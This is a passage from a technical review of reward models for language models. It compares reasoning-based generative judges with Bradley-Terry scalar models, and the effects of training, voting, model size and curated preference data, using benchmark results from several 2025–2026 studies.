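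- The base models differ. One is a Llama and the other a Qwen. When Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, their own judge scored 69.2 instead of 73.9. That change, which also removed the imitation stage, mattered more than the gap to the scalar model.
- The training data differ. Both judges learned from Skywork's preference pairs, but Chen and colleagues dropped about 30% of them because the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked. They also added 18,000 pairs on programming and mathematics.

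Most of the scalar model's lead comes from RewardBench, where it scored 92.5 and the other model scored 85.2. Their scores on RM-Bench were nearly the same, at 70.1 and 70.2.

### J1 and the order of the answers

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, without human preference labels. For 17,000 user requests, a language model produced a plausible but worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result.

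On PPE, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 55.5 to 59.8, and voting over 32 judgements raised it further to 61.3. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 65.8 to 69.6 with training, then to 70.4 with voting. Even with training and 32 votes, the small judge scored 4.5 points below the large one without training or voting, although 32 judgements from the small model take more than three times as much computation as one of equal length from the large model. On RewardBench, however, training alone brought the small judge to 85.7, about level with the untrained large judge's 85.4.

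The training algorithm also mattered more than the votes. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same synthetic data with direct preference optimization, scored 54.1 on PPE at 8 billion parameters, 5.7 points below J1, and 67.9 at 70 billion, 1.7 points below. On RewardBench, however, the larger EvalPlanner scored 93.8 and the larger J1 scored 93.3.

A pairwise judge can favour an answer because it comes first or second, which researchers call position bias. On the correctness part of PPE, the trained 8-billion-parameter judge was right 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other, but right in both orders on only 39.1% of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues then tried rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders. This raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders to 43.9% and reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy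 in each order fell by less than one percentage point.

They also trained a pointwise version, which sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. This required no pointwise labels, because the judge was rewarded whenever it gave the better answer of a pair the higher score. The order of the answers cannot affect this judge, but the judge can give both answers the same score. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%.

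Whitehouse and colleagues count ties, and verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, as failures. By that measure the pointwise judge scores much higher, at 53.8% against 43.9% for the pairwise judge. The gap mostly reflects the scoring rule. If ties counted as half a success, the average result of breaking them by coin toss, the pointwise judge would score 58.5%. The pairwise judge without the consistency reward averaged 58.8% over the two orders, so the two judges were about equally good at telling the answers apart.

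Averaging 32 scores per answer helped the pointwise judges much more than 32 votes helped the pairwise ones. It raised overall PPE accuracy from 54.5% to 60.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 57.8% to 70.0% for the 70-billion-parameter judge. Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. On the correctness part of PPE, the larger judge tied on 13.7% of pairs, so breaking those ties at random would have gained about 6.9 of the 9.8 points that averaging added. After averaging, the pointwise judges were about as accurate as the pairwise judges with 32 votes, but they needed 64 generations per pair instead of 32.

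In *RRC* (2026), another pointwise judge also gave almost the same score to answers of similar quality, because it put nearly all the probability on a single label after writing its reasoning.

Small differences between training recipes may be noise. Whitehouse and colleagues compared a reward of 0 for wrong verdicts with a negative reward, and found the negative reward slightly worse overall. GRPO should cancel this change, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages either way when there are only two possible rewards. Yet RM-Bench scores differed by 2.6 points, and scores on a test with only 205 pairs differed by 6.3. If nothing else changed, two runs of the same recipe can differ by roughly this much.

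### One long judgement or sixteen short ones

A fixed number of tokens can go into many short judgements or a few long ones. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two with the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same 6,000 preference pairs. They also trained a Bradley-Terry model on those pairs.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, generated ten judgements of each pair. The long-reasoning judge was trained to imitate the longest one with the correct verdict, then trained further with GRPO. The short-reasoning judge was trained to imitate only the explanation that QwQ gives after its long reasoning.

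| Judge | Tokens written per pair on RM-Bench | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| Short reasoning, 1 judgement | 401 | 67.5 | 78.3 |
| Short reasoning, 16 votes | 6,341 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| Long reasoning, imitation only | 3,229 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 1,799 | 75.1 | 86.4 |

Sixteen votes added about one point on each test, while one long judgement added about seven with at most half as many tokens. This makes sense, since sixteen short judgements can all miss an error that takes a long calculation to find. However, the judge had to learn to write long judgements from a reasoning model four times its size.

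Reinforcement learning then cut the tokens the judge used on RM-Bench by 44% with almost no change in accuracy, so better training reduced the need for test-time compute. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5% on new pairs from the training dataset. The final judge's advantage over the Bradley-Terry model was much smaller on HelpSteer3, a more varied set of human preferences, where it scored 73.3 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.9.

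In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made their judge worse. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge 707 difficult and varied pairs, then deleted its long reasoning and kept the short explanation at the end. After imitating these explanations and training with GRPO, a Llama-3-8B judge scored 84.1 on RewardBench. With R1's full reasoning left in, it scored 78.7, less than the 80.8 it reached without imitation. Hong and colleagues also used RewardBench and similar Llama models, so neither the benchmark nor the model explains the disagreement. But they had 6,000 examples, and perhaps 707 are too few to learn long reasoning from.

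Huang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on the same base models and preference pairs as their reasoning judges. Across two base models and two datasets, the reasoning judge scored higher on RewardBench in all four comparisons, by 0.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 8.0 points. The comparison slightly favours the reasoning judge because they report the better of two training methods for it. When they trained on the noisiest parts of one dataset, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell below chance, while the reasoning judge's changed fairly little. On the cleaner parts, the Bradley-Terry model did as well as the reasoning judge or better.

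The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the Bradley-Terry baseline. Both groups trained one on HelpSteer2 preferences, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Huang and colleagues' baseline scored 83.9 on RewardBench, while Hong and colleagues' scored 78.1. Hong and colleagues had fewer training pairs because they dropped those on which all ten of QwQ's verdicts were wrong. Their long-reasoning judge beat their own baseline by 8.3 points, but it would beat Huang and colleagues' baseline by about 2.5.

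### Training gains beside sampling gains

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) most directly compares learning to reason with taking more samples. Its judges started from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs. A baseline called DirectJudge used the same base models and pairs but learned to give its verdict immediately.

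At 7 billion parameters, DirectJudge, which writes no reasoning, scored 80.2 on RewardBench. The reasoning judge scored 82.2, and 84.8 with 16 votes, so voting added slightly more than reasoning did at this size. At 32 billion parameters, the three scores were 90.4, 91.2 and 91.9. The 7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning and 16 votes still scored 5.6 points below the 32-billion-parameter DirectJudge.

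Using a larger judge also helped more than adding votes when the judges selected the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems through a knockout tournament. Eight votes per comparison raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's result from 88.2% to 88.7%, while the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% without voting. Taking the most common answer, with no judge, gave 86.8%.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also used token limits to test the effect of reasoning length. Unlike Chen and colleagues, it applied different limits to the same trained judges. Accuracy rose with the limit for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This shows that cutting a judge's reasoning short lowers accuracy, but not that extending it past its natural length would help.

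The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Judge and test | Gain from training | Gain from more samples or longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B, RewardBench | 5.6 (untrained to fully trained) | Votes not tested; longer reasoning helped a 14B judge |
| J1, 8B, PPE | 4.3 (untrained to trained) | 1.5 (32 votes) |
| J1, 70B, PPE | 3.8 (untrained to trained) | 0.8 (32 votes) |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B, RewardBench | 2.0 (trained to answer at once, or to reason) | 2.6 (16 votes) |
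| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B, RewardBench | 0.8 (trained to answer at once, or to reason) | 0.7 (16 votes) |
| Think-RM's short-reasoning judge, 8B, RewardBench | 7.3 (untrained to trained) | 1.0 (16 votes); 7.2 (long reasoning instead) |
| Think-J, 8B, RewardBench | 15.3 (untrained to trained) | −5.4 (long reasoning instead of short) |

Every numerical comparison in the table keeps the base model fixed. The preference pairs are also fixed in the comparisons with DirectJudge, the two comparisons that replace short reasoning with long, Chen and colleagues' test against a judge without reasoning, and the comparisons with Bradley-Terry models in *Think-J* and *Think-RM*. The gains over an untrained model are harder to interpret because they combine the effects of new labels and of learning to reason. Part of the gain over DirectJudge comes from test-time compute, since the reasoning judge writes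 far more text for each verdict.

None of the five studies compared an untrained judge given extra votes with a trained judge. The votes in the table all come after training, so they show what sampling adds to training, not whether sampling could replace it. The closest evidence is from Mahan and colleagues, whose untrained judge, even with voting, stayed about six points behind their best reasoning judge on familiar data.

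Voting can also do little for a judge trained to answer immediately. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind gained only 0.2 points from five votes on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, reaching 67.4%. With five votes, a judge that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.5%, and one that reasoned in compressed internal states scored 73.0%. The direct judge gained more on precise instruction following, where five votes raised its score from 35.9% to 41.6%. But if its single verdict was sampled at random, always choosing the more likely verdict could provide much of that gain in one pass.

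## Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to written reasoning

The judges in the previous section earned a reward for picking the better answer, however narrow or wide the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss does use the margin. Researchers often contrast "generative" judges with "Bradley-Terry" models as if a developer had to choose one or the other, but the two labels refer to different things. "Generative" refers to how a judge produces its score, and "Bradley-Terry" to how developers fit scores to preferences. All four combinations exist:

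| | Fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss | Fitted in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a single pass | The standard scalar reward model | The cross-entropy classifier |
| Score after written reasoning | Ankner and colleagues' critique model | Zhang and colleagues' verifier, RM-R1, J1 |

Even a judge that answers with a single letter is close to Bradley-Terry. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a judge that reads two answers and outputs "A" or "B" without any reasoning. Let Z(A) and Z(B) be the values that the output layer computes for the two letters. As with "Yes" and "No" in Zhang and colleagues' verifier, only the difference between the two values matters:

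P("A") = σ(Z(A) − Z(B))

The ordinary next-token loss, −log P("A"), therefore has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. GRAM also uses label smoothing, which sets the training target at 90% for the right letter and 10% for the wrong one. If d is the right letter's value minus the wrong letter's, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1 × d

The extra term penalises large differences. For a single pair, the loss with this term is lowest at d = 2.2, where the judge assigns 90% probability to the right letter, while the plain loss keeps falling as d grows.

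However, Z(A) and Z(B) each depend on the whole prompt, including the other answer, so they are not scores of the individual answers, and this judge's preferences can still be circular. In a preliminary test by Wang and colleagues, a scalar model did better than the letter judge on new pairs from the training dataset but worse on RewardBench.

### Reasoning as an unobserved variable

A judge that writes reasoning first is harder to fit, because its score depends on the reasoning it samples. Ankner and colleagues avoided the problem by training the critiques with a separate imitation loss. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) derived a way to train both the reasoning and the score from preference labels alone. In their March 2026 revision, they call the method Bradley-Terry policy optimisation (BTPO).

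The judge receives one answer at a time, with an instruction to evaluate it carefully, and writes its reasoning. A second instruction then prompts it for a verdict, such as whether the answer is helpful and harmless. The score is the probability of "Yes", as in Zhang and colleagues' verifier, so every verdict is readable.

The preference data record which answer people chose but contain no reasoning, so the reasoning o is an unobserved variable. The score has to average over everything the judge might have written:

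p(y) = average over o of P("Yes" | prompt x, answer y, reasoning o)

This average takes the place of the strength w in Bradley and Terry's original formula. Writing p⁺ for the preferred answer and p⁻ for the other,

P(preferred answer wins) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

Only the ratio of the two averages matters, so 0.6 and 0.4 give the same result as 0.06 and 0.04. A 60% probability of "Yes" therefore doesn't mean that the answer has a 60% chance of being good.

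Training should maximise the logarithm of this probability:

log p⁺ − log(p⁺ + p⁻)

Both terms are logarithms of averages over all possible reasoning, which nobody can compute exactly. The usual remedy is to maximise the average of the logarithms instead, which is easy to estimate from samples and, by Jensen's inequality, is never higher than the true value. But the second term is subtracted, which reverses the inequality, so replacing both terms gives a number that may be above or below the true value.

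Suppose the "Yes" probability is always 0.5 for the preferred answer, while for the other answer it is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The true preference probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50, but the substitute gives about 0.55. Training on the substitute could therefore raise the substitute's value without improving the judge's fit to the preferences.

### The sampled gradient

Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient, which shows how each parameter affects the loss. Differentiating the loss gives

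∇loss = −[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻)

The factor in square brackets is the pair weight, which is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong order. It scales each update, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

To estimate the other factor, the judge writes n rationales for each answer. If Pᵢ is the probability of "Yes" after rationale i, and π(oᵢ) is the probability of the judge writing that rationale, then

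∇log p ≈ sum over i of ωᵢ × (∇log Pᵢ + ∇log π(oᵢ)), where ωᵢ = Pᵢ / (P₁ + … + Pₙ)

The two terms in brackets raise an answer's score in different ways. One makes the judge give the answer a higher score after the same reasoning, and the other makes it write favourable reasoning more often. For the rejected answer, the minus sign in the gradient reverses both effects.

Suppose the judge writes two rationales for each answer. The "Yes" probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 for the preferred answer, and 0.6 and 0.2 for the other. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the preference probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and the pair weight is 0.4. (The published formula for estimating the pair weight has the preferred answer's total on top, which would give 0.6, but the derivation requires the other answer's.) To decide which rationales to encourage, the method subtracts the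 average weight, 1/n, from each ω:

| Rationale | "Yes" probability | Weight ω | ω − 1/2 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, first | 0.8 | 0.67 | +0.17 | More likely |
| Preferred answer, second | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.17 | Less likely |
| Other answer, first | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | Less likely |
| Other answer, second | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | More likely |

The judge learns to write more reasoning like its generous review of the preferred answer and its harsh review of the other answer. The pair weight of 0.4 scales all four updates. If the other answer's probabilities had been 0.03 and 0.01, the preference probability would be 0.97 and the pair weight 0.03, so this pair would hardly change the judge.

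Unlike GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1, BTPO can learn from a pair even when all the sampled verdicts on it are wrong. Suppose every rationale leads to a "Yes" probability of 0.3 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the other. The rationales within each group are equally good, so training doesn't favour one over another. But the pair weight is 0.67, and training still pushes the two probabilities towards the right order.

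The method updates the verdicts first, recomputes the weights, and then updates the reasoning with the clipping rule from GRPO. Feng and colleagues sampled four rationales of up to 1,000 tokens each per answer. The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of rationales grows, but it is somewhat biased with only four.

### Results on four small models

Feng and colleagues trained judges on three datasets. The first is a sample of Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The second contains complex instructions, with preferences from an outside vendor's annotators. The third contains solutions written by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The training sets have about 14,000 to 20,000 pairs each, and the test sets have 784 to 1,000.

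Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, BTPO scored 70.4 on helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4 on instruction following and 85.4 on mathematics. A pairwise judge trained with GRPO on the same data scored 64.7, 52.2 and 53.7. The paper's appendix instead gives BTPO 60.1 on instruction following and 87.6 on mathematics. The figures 61.4 and 85.4 also appear there as scores for other base models, so they may have been copied into the main text by mistake. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with GRPO, but it does affect the much closer comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model, which scored 67.9, 58.7 and 84.5.

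These are the detailed results for all four base models, with the plain Bradley-Terry score first and BTPO second:

| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.1 → 68.5 | 57.0 → 58.7 | 76.3 → 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 → 70.4 | 58.7 → 60.1 | 84.5 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 → 70.5 | 58.7 → 61.4 | 77.2 → 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 65.2 | 80.4 → 84.2 |

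The average gain is 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on mathematics. With test sets this small, a single gain of one or two points could be due to chance, but BTPO scores higher in all 12 comparisons.

One of the published examples suggests why mathematics gained most. The problem is to simplify √242, and the rejected solution gives 22. The judge factors 242 as 2 × 11², gets 11√2 and rejects the solution. In effect it solves the problem again, as Zhang and colleagues' verifier did. The judge's reasoning is weaker on a question about making a cappuccino, where it lists missing details, such as the ratio of coffee to milk, under "harmlessness", although it rates the preferred answer above one that only points to a website.

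The table also gives some support to claim (b), that extra computation can let a judge match a larger one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with reasoning equalled or slightly beat the 7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on all three tests. The small Llama judge beat the larger Bradley-Terry model on two tests and trailed by two points on instruction following. But on helpfulness, the small Llama was ahead of the large one even without reasoning, so the larger size gave no advantage there. A 3-billion-parameter judge uses less computation than a 7-billion-parameter scalar model only if its reasoning is shorter than about 1.3 times the combined length of the prompt and answer.

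Two further experiments with Llama-3.2-3B show which parts of the method matter:

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with untrained reasoning | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the pair weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

In the second row, the original Llama model wrote reasoning about every answer, and a Bradley-Terry model then learned to score the answers with that reasoning attached. This changed the results by less than one point. Writing the reasoning took extra computation at judging time, but the reasoning was of little use until training had improved it.

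Removing the pair weight was far more damaging. Without it, training raises log p⁺ and lowers log p⁻ with equal weight on every pair. Cutting a rejected answer's "Yes" probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves this objective as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05, although the first change is useless for ranking. Much of the training can therefore go to pairs the judge already ranks correctly.

### Why the reinforcement learning baselines did so badly

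The judges trained with GRPO scored lower than plain Bradley-Terry in every comparison, often by a wide margin. On mathematics, the pairwise judges scored between 50.0 and 53.7, close to chance. Feng and colleagues conclude that treating preference modelling as a pure generation task fails because it neglects the structure of preferences. Their results are consistent with this explanation but could have several other causes.

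One difference between the judges is their output format. Feng and colleagues gave none of their judges supervised training before reinforcement learning, reasoning that the formats differ too much. BTPO doesn't need that training because it reads the verdict from a probability, but a GRPO judge has to write its verdict in an exact form. Chen and colleagues left formatting out of RM-R1's reward because the judge had already learned it by imitation. When they skipped imitation with a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

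The results don't show how common such failures were, because Feng and colleagues reported any accuracy below 50% as 50%. Suppose a judge is right on 35% of pairs, wrong on 15%, and writes something a program can't read on the other half. It is right in 70% of its readable verdicts, but its accuracy of 35% would be reported as 50%, the same as for a judge that guesses.

Position bias is another possible cause. Feng and colleagues tested pairwise judges with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. Their version of GRAM, which writes no reasoning and so can't make formatting errors, scored between 50.0% and 53.3% on instruction following. Reinforcement learning can't have caused these scores, so the pairwise setup may have been hard for these small models.

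To rule out the lack of supervised training as the cause, Feng and colleagues also tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had been trained by imitation before reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7, 52.2 and 55.0, and further training on each dataset raised only the mathematics score, to 55.9. Yet the same judge averaged 73.9 over three benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' own tests, so it is hard to explain why it would be close to chance at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The prompt may be one reason. RM-R1 was trained with instructions to write a rubric or to solve the problem first, and the pairwise prompt that Feng and colleagues published leaves these out. If they also used that prompt for RM-R1, they tested the judge without the instructions it had learned to follow.

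All the judges also gave a single greedy judgement without voting, which Feng and colleagues chose to keep compute realistic. How much voting would have narrowed the gap depends on why the baselines failed. A vote that ignored unreadable outputs could fix the failure in the example above, but repeating the question with the answers in the same order would not help a judge that always picks the first one. BTPO might also gain from extra samples, since it was trained to fit an average over many rationales but tested with only one.

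The results therefore show that the objective matters a great deal for small models trained without a supervised stage, but not that a well-prepared judge trained with a 0-or-1 reward would lose by close to 30 points. A direct test would keep BTPO's conversation and "Yes" probability and change only the reward, making it 1 when the preferred answer gets the higher probability and 0 otherwise.

### One line of reasoning for all the answers

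A later paper, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that test because it compares different rewards for the reasoning while keeping the judge's design the same. Its method, LatentRM, puts all the candidate answers in one prompt. One model writes a rubric, an evaluation and a score out of ten for each answer. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first with a scalar head, reads all this and gives each answer a number. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for two answers and a standard extension of it, the Plackett-Luce model, for longer lists.

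Because one line of reasoning z covers all the answers, the likelihood has a simpler form than in BTPO:

P(recorded ranking) = average over z of P(recorded ranking | z)

The likelihood is an average of preference probabilities, not a ratio of two averages, so Jensen's inequality applies. Training can therefore maximise the average of log P(recorded ranking | z), which is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. The reward for each piece of reasoning z is this logarithm. With two answers, the reward is −0.67 if the reasoning gives the recorded ranking a probability of 0.51, and −0.01 if it gives 0.99. A 0-or-1 reward for ranking the answers correctly would be 1 in both cases.

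Lee and colleagues compared five judges built from Qwen3-4B, four of them trained on the same 43,201 examples. On new examples from the same datasets, they measured agreement with the recorded rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Judge | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no reasoning | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
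| Written scores, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Written scores, reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning rewarded for its written ranking, plus scalar head | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The third judge, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, scored well above chance on the two outside benchmarks and reached 90.9 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench. This supports the view that weak base models or the setup caused much of the collapse in Feng and colleagues' baselines.

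Adding a fitted scalar head to such a judge raised PPE correctness by 7.9 points but RM-Bench by only 0.4. Rewarding the reasoning for the final likelihood, LatentRM's distinguishing feature, then added 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. So most of the improvement in this experiment came from fitting the scores to preferences. Some of the head's benefit may come from breaking ties, since scores written to one decimal place can be equal.

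Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a lead of 0.2 points means little. They also discarded the 40% of examples that simple text statistics predicted best before splitting the rest into training and test sets. This leaves fewer pairs that a judge can get right from surface cues, which probably hurts the scalar model on the familiar data. Even so, the scalar model beat LatentRM on the familiar safety examples (τ of 0.929 against 0.850) and on PPE's instruction-following questions (64.1 against 55.4).

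## Gains from larger models and better preference data

For most of the trained judges described so far, voting added one to three points. Raychev and colleagues also found that, for judges of creative writing, voting over five or 16 judgements brought only modest gains on top of reinforcement learning. Better preference data can add far more, even to a model that writes no reasoning.

### Better data for the same scalar model

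*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., July 2025) reported eight Bradley-Terry models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best of the standard versions averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork scalar model, built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 69.1 on the same benchmarks. The main difference is that the new model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, up from about 80,000.

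The 26 million pairs come from a pool of 40 million that the team gathered from public datasets. Human annotators first checked a small set. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using some of the human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and looked for more pairs like them. This produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the team used only reward models and language models to choose which pairs to keep, relabel or discard.

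More data helped only after this curation. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

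Liu and colleagues also compared ways of labelling in a single round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, even though it used a lot of test-time compute, with several strong models each voting repeatedly on every pair. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points.

What the annotators could look up made a large difference:

| Training data for the reward model | Average score (July 2025) |
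|---|---|
| Starting set | 71.0 |
| Plus labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| Plus labels from annotators who also had notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus labels from annotators who also used search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to judge code only after it had been run. Their labels could therefore reflect information that neither they nor the reward model had at the start.

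The new scalar models also beat most of the generative judges of the time. These are the scores that Liu and colleagues listed in July 2025:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B, scalar | 85.2 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B, scalar | 96.4 | 83.4 | 92.8 |
| J1, 8B, one judgement | 85.7 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| J1, 8B, 32 votes | – | 61.9 | – |
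| J1, 70B, one judgement | 93.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| J1, 70B, 32 votes | – | 73.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, 32 votes and filter | 90.4 | 63.2 | – |

On PPE correctness, the smallest scalar model beat DeepSeek's judge, which is 45 times larger and used 32 filtered votes. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the J1 judge of the same size by more than 20 points, while using 32 votes raised J1's score by 2.7 points.

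This comparison favours better data over more votes, but it doesn't show that scalar models beat generative ones in general. J1 was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, and none of these generative judges were trained on Skywork's 26 million. It's uncertain whether they would have gained as much from that data. *CDRRM* (March 2026) reported that a generative judge guided by written criteria improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then levelled off up to 20,000. The criteria may make the task easy to learn, or the additional examples may have been no more useful than Skywork's uncurated ones.

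### What more parameters add

With the data fixed, larger models generally do better. In July 2025, the Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The earlier RM-R1 judges, which write out their reasoning, gained a similar 7.3 points between 7 and 32 billion. But the choice of base model can matter as much as its size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama version of Skywork-V2 scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 version.

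A larger model may also gain little if the data are poor. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the older Skywork pairs, and the model scored 66.9 on RM-Bench. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on the same pairs, scored 67.6. Different groups trained these models, so the comparison is rough.

The widest test of size is from May 2025. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Bradley-Terry models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They then measured the loss on other benchmarks, which they sorted into three kinds:

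- Adversarial tests contain well-written answers with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a reply that misses the question. The loss fell steadily with more training data at every size.
- Objective tests have known right answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The 1.5-billion model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six.
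- Subjective tests record which answer people, or GPT-4, liked better. More data didn't help at any size, and the 72-billion model did about as well as the 7-billion one.

Style explains part of the last result. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed level on the rest. The larger models were therefore less biased towards long answers, while some of the people and models whose preferences served as the standard still had that bias. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on human preferences. More training data still brought no improvement there, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

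These results also measure loss rather than accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise even if the model ranks just as many pairs correctly as before.

The same study reports accuracy for models that received further training on smaller preference datasets. That makes it possible to compare the effect of size with the effect of data on three parts of PPE (May 2025, corrected for style):

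| Model and preference data | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH) | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 7,000 pairs | 63.6 | 71.0 | 63.3 |
| 7B, 800,000 pairs | 68.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |
| 72B, 7,000 pairs | 70.2 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| 72B, 800,000 pairs | 79.0 | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| 72B, 15 million forum pairs, then 800,000 | 79.3 | 83.0 | 68.9 |

On knowledge questions, the larger model gained 7 to 11 points over the smaller one. On mathematics, it gained almost nothing, but the larger dataset added 8 or 9 points. The two datasets also differ in prompts and annotators, so the gain is not due to dataset size alone. On human preferences, no single change in the table added more than 3.4 points.

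Skywork's models show a similar split on RewardBench 2. As the Qwen3 versions grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their score for spotting factual errors rose from 58.2 to 79.8, but their mathematics score rose only from 71.6 to 77.0. Mathematics scores seem to depend more on the base model. Malik and colleagues found in June 2025 that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat their 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models in mathematics, whichever preference data they used.

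### When a stronger verifier helps

A larger verifier isn't equally useful on every problem. In *Variation in Verification* (September 2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model also checked the others' solutions, giving written reasoning and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers measured the share of correct solutions each verifier accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected. The average of the two is balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a verifier that guesses.

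Each problem's difficulty was rated by how often the 15 models solved it. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve problems (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. Balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and did not improve in the other two subjects.

Incorrect solutions from stronger models were also harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one incorrect solution, so the gap is not just due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, while strong models are more likely to make one mistake early, such as missing a case,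 and then reason consistently from it. The two Qwen models may also share some mistakes, but nearly all the verifiers had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors.

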